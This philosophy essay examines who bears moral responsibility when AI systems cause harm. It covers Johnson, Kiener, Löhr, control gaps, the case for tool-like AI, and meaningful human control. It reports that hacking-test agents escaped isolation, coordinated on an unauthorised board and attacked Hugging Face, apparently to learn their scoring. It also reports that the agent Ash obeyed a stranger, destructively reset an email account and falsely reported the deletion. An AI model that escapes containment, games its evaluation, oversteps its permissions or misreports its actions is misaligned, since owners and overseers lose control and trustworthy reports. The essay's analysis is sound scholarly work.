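Matthias and Sparrow seem to expect that people will build learning machines because they are so useful, use them despite being unable to control them, and then find that nobody is responsible. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, thinks this misunderstands both responsibility and how technology develops. She doubts that a machine's nature settles who is responsible for it, and looks instead at the practices people adopt.

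There are many precedents for such practices. Johnson cites Nagenborg and colleagues, who hold that engineers must answer for risky products as part of their profession, even if they cannot control those products. Other writers she discusses would extend product liability or the law on employers and agents. She also warns that predictions can influence what people build. A vision of the future attracts money and research, and can make people comfortable with it before it arrives. If engineers hear often enough that nobody can be responsible for autonomous machines, they may feel free to build machines for which nobody is responsible.

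*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, which came out of a project Johnson worked on, asks developers to ensure that people can be responsible for what artificial agents do. It advises them to consider which tasks to give to people and which to machines, and to assign responsibilities to match. The taxi company could do this by naming an engineer who must approve every software update and can stop the fleet, so that after a crash the engineer could not say that updates were someone else's job.

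Johnson's argument shows that a gap is not inevitable, and that people who choose to build a machine cannot treat its existence as outside their control. It leaves open whether a gap exists in the meantime. Assigning a duty also does not guarantee that someone will be culpable. If the engineer checks every update impeccably and a taxi still injures someone, blaming the engineer would be unfair, whatever the job description says. Johnson's recommendations are also close to the case for tools, since both ask people to design machines around human responsibility.

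### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty with AI is an abundance of responsible people. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to call it bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. The child's parents are entitled to ask what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person can have it without having done anything wrong, provided they caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

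Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I promise my children a trip to the beach and then cannot take them, my reason for going remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe. Having failed, he can still respect the family by answering to them.

When AI causes harm, many people are in the lorry driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer called Carol designs a car to speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the sensors sometimes mistake a brief gap in fog for one. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan each contributed to a harm they had a duty to guard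 against, so both must answer for it. The same goes for testers, regulators and executives who contributed. Adding more contributors does not excuse anyone, because this kind of responsibility is not divided among them.

However, if Carol's backup system would have failed but Dan's settings cause a crash first, Kiener holds that only Dan is answerable, since Carol's system contributed nothing. That seems a little lenient on Carol, because her users would surely want to hear about the faulty backup. She has a separate duty to fix it, whether or not there is a crash.

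When hundreds of people are accountable, it is impractical to demand answers from all of them and arbitrary to pick out a few. Kiener thinks it would help if suitable people volunteered. But the argument for designing AI as tools is about culpability rather than accountability, and Carol and Dan can both owe the victim an answer without either deserving blame. Kiener foresees this objection and replies that believers in the gap must explain why we would still need blame if everyone involved really did answer to the victims. People could still be blamed when the answers revealed a fault.

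That is a strong reply for most road accidents, but it is harder to accept in Sparrow's case. If a hundred engineers and officers each truthfully told the dead soldiers' relatives that they had taken every care, the relatives would have answers but still have nobody to blame for the deliberate bombing of men who had surrendered. Sparrow and Königs disagree about whether the relatives would then lack anything they are entitled to.

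### A chatbot's promises

Löhr accepts that many familiar cases may be accidents but thinks that chatbots create a different kind of gap. The argument concerns speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as asserting, ordering and promising. If I tell you that the bank is open on Sunday, I owe it to you to be right. If I promise to mow your lawn, you in particular can complain if I do not. Löhr thinks it is hard to make sense of a promise that binds no one.

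Löhr imagines a future Amazon home assistant that learns its owner's habits. The owner asks it to turn the oven on at 6 pm. It agrees, but the owner comes home to cold food. Amazon sends a technician, who finds nothing wrong. The device needs time to learn, as the manual warned. Löhr concludes that Amazon did not break a promise, because it made none about the oven. The assistant did break one, but it cannot be accountable. We cannot simply call this an accident, because a promise is something one party owes another.

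Other philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy that speaks for the company or person behind it. Löhr agrees that this works when someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant and receives socks, since the contract was always with Amazon. It works less well for the thousands of remarks that nobody at Amazon chose or could have predicted. Löhr therefore thinks we must either stretch the idea of responsibility to cover chatbots or admit that they do not really assert or promise anything, which leaves us without good words for what they do.

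The second option seems less troubling than Löhr suggests. We can say that the device produced a sentence that looked like a promise, and that its owner reasonably relied on it. If the company designed it to talk that way knowing people would rely on it, the company may be to blame for misleading them. The case also depends on the assistant still learning after its sale, which most language models do not do. Cold food also hardly calls for blame. A more serious version would be an assistant that promises to remind someone to take heart medicine and does not. That failure would again be either an accident or negligence, depending on whether the company had tested the reminders and warned users not to depend on them. Löhr does show that when a machine talks like a person, its users may come to expect someone to be answerable to them.

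### Gaps without machines

Philosophers also discuss missing responsibility in groups, often calling it a "responsibility void". *Responsibility Gaps* describes a standard case. A three-person committee will cut staff pay to fund a safety measure only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Each member says no to just one question, and each rejects a different one. Every question passes by two votes to one, so the pay cut goes ahead, although every member thinks one of the conditions is not met. If an employee complains, each member will say they were against the cut.

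Each member had control, because they could have blocked the cut by changing a yes to a no. That would have meant voting against their honest opinion on that question, so their excuse is that they voted as they should have. They also knew the voting rule, and whoever chose it could have foreseen this kind of result.

Two formal papers from 2025 define such cases precisely. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count someone as responsible for a bad outcome if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. A responsibility gap is the set of all combinations of actions that lead to the bad outcome with nobody responsible in this sense. In one example, two factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river.

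| Factory A | Factory B | Fish | Responsible if both decide at once | Responsible if B decides second, knowing A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dumps | dumps | die | nobody | nobody |
| dumps | holds back | die | nobody | nobody |
| holds back | dumps | die | nobody | B |
| holds back | holds back | live | – | – |

If the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish will live, because the other might dump, so all three deadly combinations are in the gap. If B decides second and A has held back, B can save the fish and is therefore responsible if it dumps. This leaves only the two combinations in which A dumps in the gap. Jiang and Naumov add that A could have avoided this gap by holding back, since B would then have been responsible for any deaths. They call this second-order responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. They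 prove that if each of *n* agents acts once in a fixed sequence, at least one of them is always responsible at some order up to *n*.

Making decisions in sequence does not always remove the first kind of gap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a US state where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. If the board refuses first, the governor can no longer save the prisoner, and the board could not have done so alone. So neither is responsible for the execution by this definition, even if the prisoner was innocent.

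The definition excuses too many wrongdoers. In the second row of the table, factory A poisons the river by itself, yet under the definition it is not responsible because B might have done the same. A board that refuses clemency to an innocent prisoner without reading the file is also plainly to blame. Many of these voids arise because the definition requires a guarantee, which is much more control than blame ordinarily needs.

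Committees and ferry companies show that people can produce shortfalls of blame without machines, but AI can add new ones. The theorem about higher orders guarantees only that some *agent* is responsible. Suppose an autonomous program runs factory A. When it dumps the pollutant, the only agent with second-order responsibility is the program, and premise (3) rules out blaming it. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for artificial agents should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. That is reasonable if the owner let the program control the valves without limits. But if the owner took every reasonable precaution, there is a shortfall that an all-human group would not have had.

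### From missing blame to missing control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, want to drop the idea of a responsibility gap and talk about control instead. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. If the machine understands moral reasons and can act on them, it can bear the blame itself. If it does not, they think philosophers have overlooked either that the harm was an accident, so blame is not fitting, or that someone is indirectly to blame, like a drunk driver who could have acted earlier. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, include designers, manufacturers and regulators among those who may be indirectly to blame.

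Their positive proposal is to focus on control gaps. A machine can do great damage without being able to recognise a moral reason against it. A control gap exists when the control a machine exercises falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. Such gaps expose people to unacceptable risks, so there is a duty to close them. This could mean building machines that are moral agents, putting people in meaningful control, engineering the machines to be safer, or controlling them through social rules.

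A control gap can exist before anyone is hurt. The taxi company that skipped a test was running cars with too little control from the first day, and that would have been true even if the cars had had no accidents all year. Nobody has to find a culprit before asking the company to fix them. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) makes a related proposal, to replace the "defective" concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control.

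This approach is more practical than searching for a culprit, but it does not quite prove that responsibility gaps do not exist. If everyone behind Sparrow's aircraft took proper care, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would have to call the bombing an accident, which is a strange word for something the aircraft did on purpose. Their proposal also does not answer all of the case for designing AI as tools. Someone unconcerned with blame could still want machines that people understand and can stop, because such machines are less likely to hurt anyone.

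### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

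California is in effect arguing that OpenAI was negligent, and that argument depends heavily on how we describe what OpenAI should have foreseen. It is easy to foresee that an agent in a hacking test might attack a real system, but much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board to find out about their scores. OpenAI could admit that it should have foreseen an attack but say that the agents' coordination surprised it.

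The best way to choose between the descriptions is probably to ask what precautions the foreseeable danger called for, and whether they would have prevented what happened. Anyone who tests hacking agents has a reason to keep them away from other people's computers. If reasonable isolation would have stopped the attack, it hardly matters that nobody predicted the message board, just as a zookeeper who leaves the lion's cage open is not excused because the lion left by an unexpected route. Surprise is a better excuse if OpenAI isolated the agents as well as anyone then knew how to, and they got out in a way that no competent engineer would have thought of. That excuse is weaker if some of the 80 or more losses of control that the state alleges came before July.

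Even if California is right, its suit is against a company. Perhaps one engineer configured a network badly, another misread a warning, and a manager was in a hurry. Someone who believes in the gap would say that none of these lapses deserves as much blame as an attack on another company. Johnson would point to the decisions behind the test, such as whether to run so many agents at once and who could stop them. Kiener would expect all these people to answer for their part, and California makes the same kind of demand when it complains that OpenAI withheld information about other incidents. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could say that a control gap existed as soon as the agents could reach outside systems, whoever is at fault.

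The sceptics' view would be hardest to defend if OpenAI were found to have taken every reasonable precaution. They would then have to call the break-in an accident, even though about 700 agents took part, seemingly for a reason, and a person who broke into Hugging Face for the same reason would be to blame.

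## What it means to keep AI a tool, and whether tools close the gap

Premise (5) holds that keeping AI tool-like would restore the control and foresight that make it fair to blame someone. None of the three writers who did most to establish the problem argued for this. Matthias called giving up learning machines "not a realistic option". Sparrow opposed one use of machines, sending autonomous weapons into battle. Danaher did not object to autonomous robots. When he mentioned robots that are "little more than tools", he was explaining which robots he had in mind, not recommending a design.

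The case for tools therefore comes mostly from other people, many of whom have reasons that have little to do with blame.

### Robots as servants

The best-known case for keeping AI a tool is *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), in which the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as servants they own. She holds that a robot can be a servant without being a person, and that it is wrong to let anyone think robots are people, which they easily do. When Bryson worked on a humanoid robot in the mid-1990s, well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it, although the robot did not work at all.

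Bryson would assign blame for a robot's actions as we do with any other tool. She sees no more reason to expect moral agency from a mobile gun than from a dishwasher. Damage is ordinarily the operator's fault, but if the robot malfunctions because it was poorly made, the manufacturer may be at fault and the operator can sue. Blaming the robot would protect the people responsible for it. Bryson compares this to blaming the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison on a few "bad apple" privates, when the chain of command had created the conditions they worked in.

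She also thinks it would be wrong to build robots to which we would have the same obligations as to a person. This matters for control as well as for the robots. The owner of an ordinary robot can switch it off or wipe its memory without needing its consent. If the robot could suffer, or had a life that mattered to it, its owner might have to choose between wronging the robot and letting it keep running.

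Bryson disputes the claim that learning takes control away from people. She points out that people determine a robot's behaviour, even if only by choosing how it learns, and that no robots would exist if people had not decided to build them. Matthias could accept both points. The manufacturer in his lift example chose the learning algorithm and chose to sell the lift, but could not have predicted the executive's long wait. Bryson's rule identifies whom to approach when a robot does damage, but it does not show that this person had enough control and foresight to deserve blame.

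One of her own examples also counts against relying on tools. At an unstaffed railway station, machines may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk at a small rural station could. But if a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi that will get you to the airport in time. A ticket machine is clearly a tool, but the passengers still have nobody to turn to, because the company removed the staff, which it could do without any AI.

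### Partners or instruments

The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed a different model in 2018, in which people and machines work together. Nyholm thinks a self-driving car has "supervised agency", meaning that it pursues a goal within certain rules while someone with authority over it can stop it or take over. He compares this with an adult and a child who rob a bank. The adult had the idea and would step in with orders if necessary, but the child holds the gun and does most of the work. We would hold the adult responsible. Nyholm thinks a person who supervises a car on autopilot is responsible in the same way. He thinks the manufacturer is responsible if it monitors the car and keeps updating it to drive as the manufacturer prefers.

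Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees about who is responsible but denies that the car is anybody's partner. Acting together takes a shared intention, which two friends on a walk have and two strangers walking side by side lack. Köhler thinks Michael Bratman's account of shared intention is the most favourable to Nyholm. It requires each person to intend that they act together and to fit their plans to the other's, and both must know this. A car can do its job without meeting any of these conditions. It only needs to aim for an address, and the passenger only needs to intend to use it to get home. Other accounts are even less favourable. Margaret Gilbert's, for example, requires partners to take on obligations to each other, which a car cannot do.

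Köhler thinks we should look instead at how people use animals. Dogs, horses and cats can act, but they cannot be responsible for what they do, and people have long used them as instruments. Someone who breeds and trains attack dogs has to train each dog properly, make sure its handler can control it, and warn the handler about the risks. The handler has to keep the dog from hurting bystanders. A breeder or handler who neglects these duties is responsible if the dog injures someone. Köhler expects stricter duties for AI, because designers have much more control over a program than breeders have over a dog. He also argues that it makes no difference whether the instrument is an agent. If a dog and an erratic machine each have a 5% chance of injuring a bystander, a person takes the same risk by using either one.

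This seems right, but it does not support premise (5). A police dog is an instrument in Köhler's sense without being tool-like in the narrow sense. It reacts to things its handler has not noticed, and nobody can inspect what it has learned. If Köhler is right, we can work out who is responsible for what AI agents do without first redesigning them. Using something as an instrument also does not guarantee that someone will be to blame. If the breeder and the handler did everything they should have and the dog still bites a child, Köhler would call it an accident.

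### What makes a system tool-like

Bryson distinguishes two questions about how we should think of robots: what we are really producing, and what we should try to build. The two are easy to confuse. The title of the Oxford Internet Institute's article *AI is not an agent AI is a tool* describes what AI already is. But the article also cites a recommendation by the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas to develop AI systems as intelligent tools and not as proxies for human agency. That advice would be pointless if AI systems could only be tools.

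An agent can be a tool, though the title also treats the two as opposites. Even AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, is an agent by Köhler's standard because it represents the state of the board, aims to win and chooses its moves accordingly, but people can still use it as a tool.

Sparrow's aircraft is a tool in the broad sense and still leaves a responsibility gap, so being a tool in that sense is not enough to close the gap. Premise (5) therefore requires the claim that people ought to build systems that are tool-like in the narrow sense. Being tool-like in this sense involves at least seven properties, which help satisfy different conditions for blame.

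| Property | What it helps to restore | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| People set its purposes | Control condition, as regards the aim | It may pursue a harmless aim by harmful means |
| It acts only on instruction | Control condition, as regards whether it acts at all | The instruction may be as vague as "make me lots of money" |
| Its scope is limited | Both conditions, because fewer kinds of harm are possible | A narrow task can still be dangerous |
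| Its behaviour is predictable | Epistemic condition | Someone may see the harm coming and be unable to prevent it |
| People can inspect it | Epistemic condition beforehand, accountability afterwards | Nobody may look in time or understand what they see |
| People can stop it | Control condition | They have to notice that something is wrong |
| It has a named owner | Neither condition, but it settles who has to answer | The owner may have done nothing wrong |

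A system does not always need all seven, because one can sometimes make up for another. Köhler's example is chess programs, which play better than any human, so nobody can predict their moves. This does no harm, because they can only move pieces on a board. Suppose a hospital pharmacy lets a program order medicines overnight without anyone approving each order. If the program can buy only from three suppliers and only up to a fixed quantity, the pharmacist can still foresee roughly the worst that could happen.

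Other substitutions do not work. A stop button is little use to someone who does not know anything is wrong. MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped the agent, but barely looked at what it was doing.

Naming an owner can make it somebody's job to get control and foresight, though it does not directly provide either. If the pharmacy puts one pharmacist in charge of the program and that pharmacist never checks what it orders, they cannot excuse themselves by saying they didn't know. If nobody is in charge, each member of staff can reasonably assume someone else is checking.

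### Whose instructions the agent follows

No one controls a system that takes instructions from everyone, even if it acts only when instructed. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with language-model agents, often trying to break them. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and free use of a computer. They were fairly tool-like in several respects. Each had an owner who could change its permissions, and its standing instructions were in files that people could read. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act on their own, and people prompted most of what they did.

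But they did most of what other people asked unless it looked obviously harmful. When one researcher claimed to be short of time, an agent called Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but when a researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number included. *Agents of Chaos* concludes that agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. Part of the reason is that a language model receives its owner's instructions and everybody else's words as a single stream of text. The text may name the owner, but the model has no reliable way to check who is writing.

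The agents did refuse some requests. One would not forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher presented the request. Another would not alter stored emails. An agent called Doug refused to move a file for a researcher, then warned a second agent, Mira, which had already done so. The two agreed on a more cautious policy. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study shows that these things can happen, but not how often.

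The most destructive case began when a researcher who did not own Ash asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the email account as a "nuclear" option, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. The owner lost an email setup that had taken a long time to build. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

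*Agents of Chaos* asks who was at fault and leaves the question open. The candidates include the person who made the request, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers of the agent software and the company that trained the model. Fault would be easier to assign outside an experiment. Someone who knowingly approves the destruction of another person's email setup is to blame, and an owner who gives an agent that obeys strangers free use of a computer is probably negligent.

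Blame would be harder to assign if a stranger had made an innocent request and the agent had reset the account without asking, because the stranger would not have directed anything harmful and the owner would not have directed anything. So people can direct a system in the sense that matters for blame only if the system can identify who is entitled to direct it. Ash's false report also shows that people need a way to inspect a system without relying on its own account of what it did.

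### Tools that leave a gap and agents that do not

Matthias's program for finding lung cancer only classifies images. People set its purpose, it runs only when someone gives it a biopsy, and anyone can switch it off. By most of the listed criteria, it is as much a tool as a thermometer. But nobody can read from its network why it classified a particular biopsy as cancerous, and the clinic has no pathologist who could check. The doctor knows roughly how often the program is wrong but not in which cases. If a false alarm frightens a healthy patient, the doctor may have had good reason to rely on the program and still be unable to explain the mistake. A second test or a visiting pathologist would help more than taking away a system's power to act, which does not make it less opaque.

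A human decision does not always help either. Suppose an air force responds to Sparrow by putting a pilot back in the aircraft and having the AI only mark targets on a display. The AI marks the surrendering soldiers as an attacking column, and the pilot, who cannot see the difference from the air, bombs them. The pilot decided to drop the bomb and could have refused, but did not know that the soldiers were surrendering. If the pilot, the developers and the commanders all took proper care, nobody is to blame. The pilot has more control than the commander of an autonomous aircraft has, but the epistemic condition still fails.

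Systems that only provide information can be dangerous. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues use the case to warn against handing control to autonomous systems, but it also shows the value of a second source of information, which the pilot with the display lacks.

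A system can also act by itself without leaving a responsibility gap. Suppose a program runs a dam's gates for a year without human input, and its engineers have proved that it will open them whenever the water reaches a certain height, and at no other time. The people who chose that height and switched the program on knew what it would do. If the released water floods a village, they are as responsible as if they had opened the gates by hand, just as soldiers are responsible for the mines they bury.

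Responsibility therefore seems to depend on control and foresight, and how much a machine does by itself is only a rough guide to whether people have them. This is a problem for premise (5). If "tool-like" means that an identified person directs, understands and can stop the system, then tool-like systems restore control and foresight more or less by definition, but engineers can't use the premise to decide what to build. If it means that a system has no goals or cannot act, the premise gives engineers a usable design rule, but the cancer program and the pilot's display are counterexamples.

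A defender could make the weaker claim that less agentic systems are usually easier to control and predict. This is plausible, since it is easier to predict what a program will do if it can only answer questions than if it can also send emails, spend money and rewrite its own instructions. But this is an engineering claim that could be false for particular systems. It also does not rule out getting the same benefits while giving up less machine autonomy, which is the aim of theories of meaningful human control.

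### Proposals for less agentic AI

Recent proposals for limiting agents are mostly based on safety concerns. Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, a program prints what the model produces. At the next level, the model chooses which path the program takes, and at the one after that, it chooses how to run functions that people have selected. A multi-step agent decides which functions to use, when and how, so the developers control only which functions exist. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, and Mitchell and colleagues consider the system to be in control. They think nobody should build such agents, and prefer systems that people still partly control.

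Their reason is that the risks to people, especially to their safety, privacy and security, grow as people give up control. They mention moral responsibility only in connection with autonomous weapons. The levels are still useful for working out whom to blame. If a multi-step agent makes a payment it should not have, we can ask the developer why it had a payment function. If an agent wrote the payment function itself, nobody chose to give it that function, but somebody did choose to let it write and run code.

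A lower level does not mean that less can go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent connected to a bank account to make purchases could also empty the account without writing any code. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were already at or close to the highest level, since they could write scripts, install software and edit their own instructions.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. It also suggests ways to make agents less dangerous, such as limiting what an agent knows, what it can do and how far ahead it can plan. Without appealing to blame, the paper argues that people could permanently lose control of superhuman agents, and that this calls for precaution even though nobody knows how likely it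 is.

One proposed use of Scientist AI would affect blame, though. It could act as a guardrail on other systems, estimating the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is above a limit people have set. Suppose a hospital sets the limit at 1 in 10,000. The guardrail estimates the risk of a medication change at 1 in 20,000 and allows it, and the patient dies. The hospital cannot say that the risk was unforeseeable, because it had already decided to accept risks of that size. Whether it is culpable depends on whether the limit was reasonable. But if the true risk was 1 in 50 and the hospital had no way of knowing that, it is in the same position as the pilot with the display.

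Even a system that only makes predictions can affect what happens. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that changes how people vote. They suggest asking Scientist AI what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence on the world, so that it cannot make its own forecasts come true.

### How the word "tool" can shift blame

An opinion essay in Undark (2026) argues that an AI agent can produce reasons and simulate regret but cannot bear a penalty, repair damage or ask for forgiveness. If we treat it as a moral person, people and institutions may be tempted to let it take responsibility in their place. Bryson shares this worry. The experiment in which people held a company less responsible when researchers described its AI as an agent suggests that the worry is justified.

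But calling a system a tool can also hide what its makers did. Under Bryson's rule, responsibility falls first on the operator, and on the manufacturer only if the product malfunctions because of poor manufacturing. The rule doesn't cover products that work as their makers intended but were carelessly designed. Somebody chose the default instructions that encouraged MJ Rathbun to rewrite its own personality file, and the operator may never have thought about them. If we treat Rathbun only as the operator's tool, we will not ask about that choice.

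Companies can also blame users directly. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter and other networks, and it was soon posting racist messages. Microsoft's first statement blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the chatbot. Those users did behave badly, but Microsoft had decided to let a chatbot learn from strangers and talk to the public, and within days it apologised for not anticipating the abuse.

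Sometimes it is unclear who the user is. The user of an ordinary car is its driver, but a driverless taxi has no human driver. In February 2016 the US road safety regulator told Google that it would treat the self-driving system, rather than anyone in the car, as the driver. If such a taxi is anyone's tool, it is the operating company's, not the passenger's.

People are most tempted to blame the user when the stakes are high. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that agents already delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents, and that nobody can simply take back a wrong output. Suppose a small law firm buys an agent to organise its files, and the agent deletes the records of a client's case. The vendor replies that the agent is only a tool and that the firm should have supervised it. That reply is fair only if the firm knew the agent could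 delete records and had a practical way to prevent it.

The firm decides what to ask the agent to do and can switch it off. The vendor decides most of the rest, including what the agent can delete by default, how thoroughly to test it, what records it keeps of its actions and whether it can tell a partner in the firm from a stranger who emails it. Köhler's comparison with dog breeders is more helpful here than Bryson's rule, because it makes the seller responsible for ensuring that the buyer can control what they have bought. If the vendor did not ensure this, it has not sold the firm a tool-like system and cannot fairly blame the firm for treating it as one.

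## Meaningful human control as tracking and tracing

Premise (6) is that no remedy with fewer drawbacks would work as well as keeping AI tool-like. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the best-developed alternative in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it had no precise definition, and gave it two conditions, tracking and tracing. They think people can remain responsible for what a system does if it meets both conditions, even when it does a great deal without human input.

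### Control over one's own actions

Both conditions come from a 1998 theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about what sort of control people need over an action to be morally responsible for it. Their answer concerns the "mechanism" behind the action, meaning the process that led the person to act, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving.

The mechanism has to respond to reasons. It must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many situations, and to act on them in some. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and agree that they ought to go out, yet be unable to leave the house. They are not to blame, because the phobia stops them from acting on a reason they recognise. People who respond to reasons can still act badly. A thief who understands why stealing is wrong, and would have left the wallet alone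 if its owner had looked poor, is responsible for taking it.

The mechanism also has to be the person's own. Someone brainwashed by a cult may respond to reasons, but those reasons are the cult's. Fischer and Ravizza think that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, they must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them because of this, and they need suitable evidence for both beliefs. A person can also take responsibility for a process outside their own head. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, has chosen to rely on chance and remains responsible for the decision.

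### From a person to a system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. Their "system" includes the machine's designers and users, its surroundings, and the rules that apply to it.

Tracking extends the idea of responding to reasons. A system meets this condition if it responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. It responds to a reason, or tracks it, if it would behave differently were the reason different, just as a thermometer would show a different reading if the temperature were different. This sense of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system also has to track the relevant facts, since a drone cannot carry out its commander's wish to spare children if it cannot detect whether any are present.

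A system can perform well without tracking the right thing. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and appeared to make no mistakes. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program relied on the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking does not have to be perfect, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for a given use.

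Tracing extends the idea of ownership. It requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets both of these conditions:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them because of what it does.

Philosophers already used "tracing" for cases like the drunk driver, whose responsibility leads back to the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also let responsibility lead back to other people. For example, an airline pilot ought to check before a flight whether the collision avoidance system will let them do what they should in an emergency, but has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this. If the pilot was not at fault and the engineers or inspectors failed to do their part, responsibility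 for a crash may lead back to them.

### One car, four versions

Suppose a car can drive itself on motorways, while its owner, Nadia, drives it everywhere else. Erik is the manufacturer's chief safety engineer.

In the first version, the car reliably recognises other vehicles and prompts Nadia to take over well before it reaches situations it cannot handle. If she does not respond, it slows down and stops in the emergency lane. Erik knows the car's limits, can delay its release, and accepts that people will blame him if he releases it too early. The car meets both conditions, even when Nadia has fallen asleep.

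Now suppose the sensors sometimes mistake a white lorry for the sky. Erik has seen the test results and knows that people could rightly blame him, but he approves the car to meet a deadline. Tracking fails because the car does not respond to Nadia's wish to get home alive, but tracing succeeds because Erik understands both the car and his own responsibility for it. If the car drives into a lorry, Erik is clearly to blame, so a failure of tracking does not by itself create a responsibility gap.

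In the third version the sensors work well again, but the engineers believe that the terms and conditions have passed all responsibility to the driver. Nadia accepts that responsibility, but badly overestimates how quickly she could take over. The engineers understand the car, and Nadia understands that she may have to answer for it, but nobody understands both. The car may drive safely for years even though the tracing condition is not met. If it injures someone, it will be hard to find a person who knew its limits and also felt responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split between programmers and military commanders, in which each group leaves to the other something the other cannot do, and conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap. That conclusion may be too generous to the engineers, who can be culpable for a risk even if they wrongly think they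 have passed responsibility for it to the driver.

The fourth version of Nadia's car has both faults: its sensors can mistake a white lorry for the sky, and nobody both knows its limits and feels responsible for it. Tracking and tracing both fail, as they arguably did in a real crash in 2016. A Tesla Model S on autopilot did not detect a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died. Tesla replied that he should have been monitoring the car and had ignored several warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, point out that the car would have responded if he had braked. But it did not respond to his more general wish to arrive safely, because it neither detected the lorry nor stopped when he failed to react to its warnings. Tracing may have failed because he had too little training to supervise such a car and because the name "autopilot"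 misled him about how much supervision it needed.

### From a turn of the wheel to the aims of society

The Tesla responded to some of its driver's reasons and not to others. To describe such cases, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. The closest are immediate intentions, such as braking or turning right, followed by plans, such as getting home, and then society's norms and values, including traffic law. More distant reasons are usually more general and typically belong to different people. For example, the intentions and plans are the driver's, while governments express their aims through laws.

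Only the order of the reasons matters, not the length of the delay. Even if a vehicle on Mars responds to a driver on Earth 14 minutes late, the driver's intention to steer is still the nearest reason.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple policy that a car could follow. It should ignore any reason that conflicts with a more distant one, and respond to the nearest of those that remain. In their example, Lucy chooses to drive herself home in thick fog. The car lets her, but swerves when she is about to hit a wreck, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. John comes to the same wreck and wants to drive past. His car takes over the controls, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue people outranks his plan to go home.

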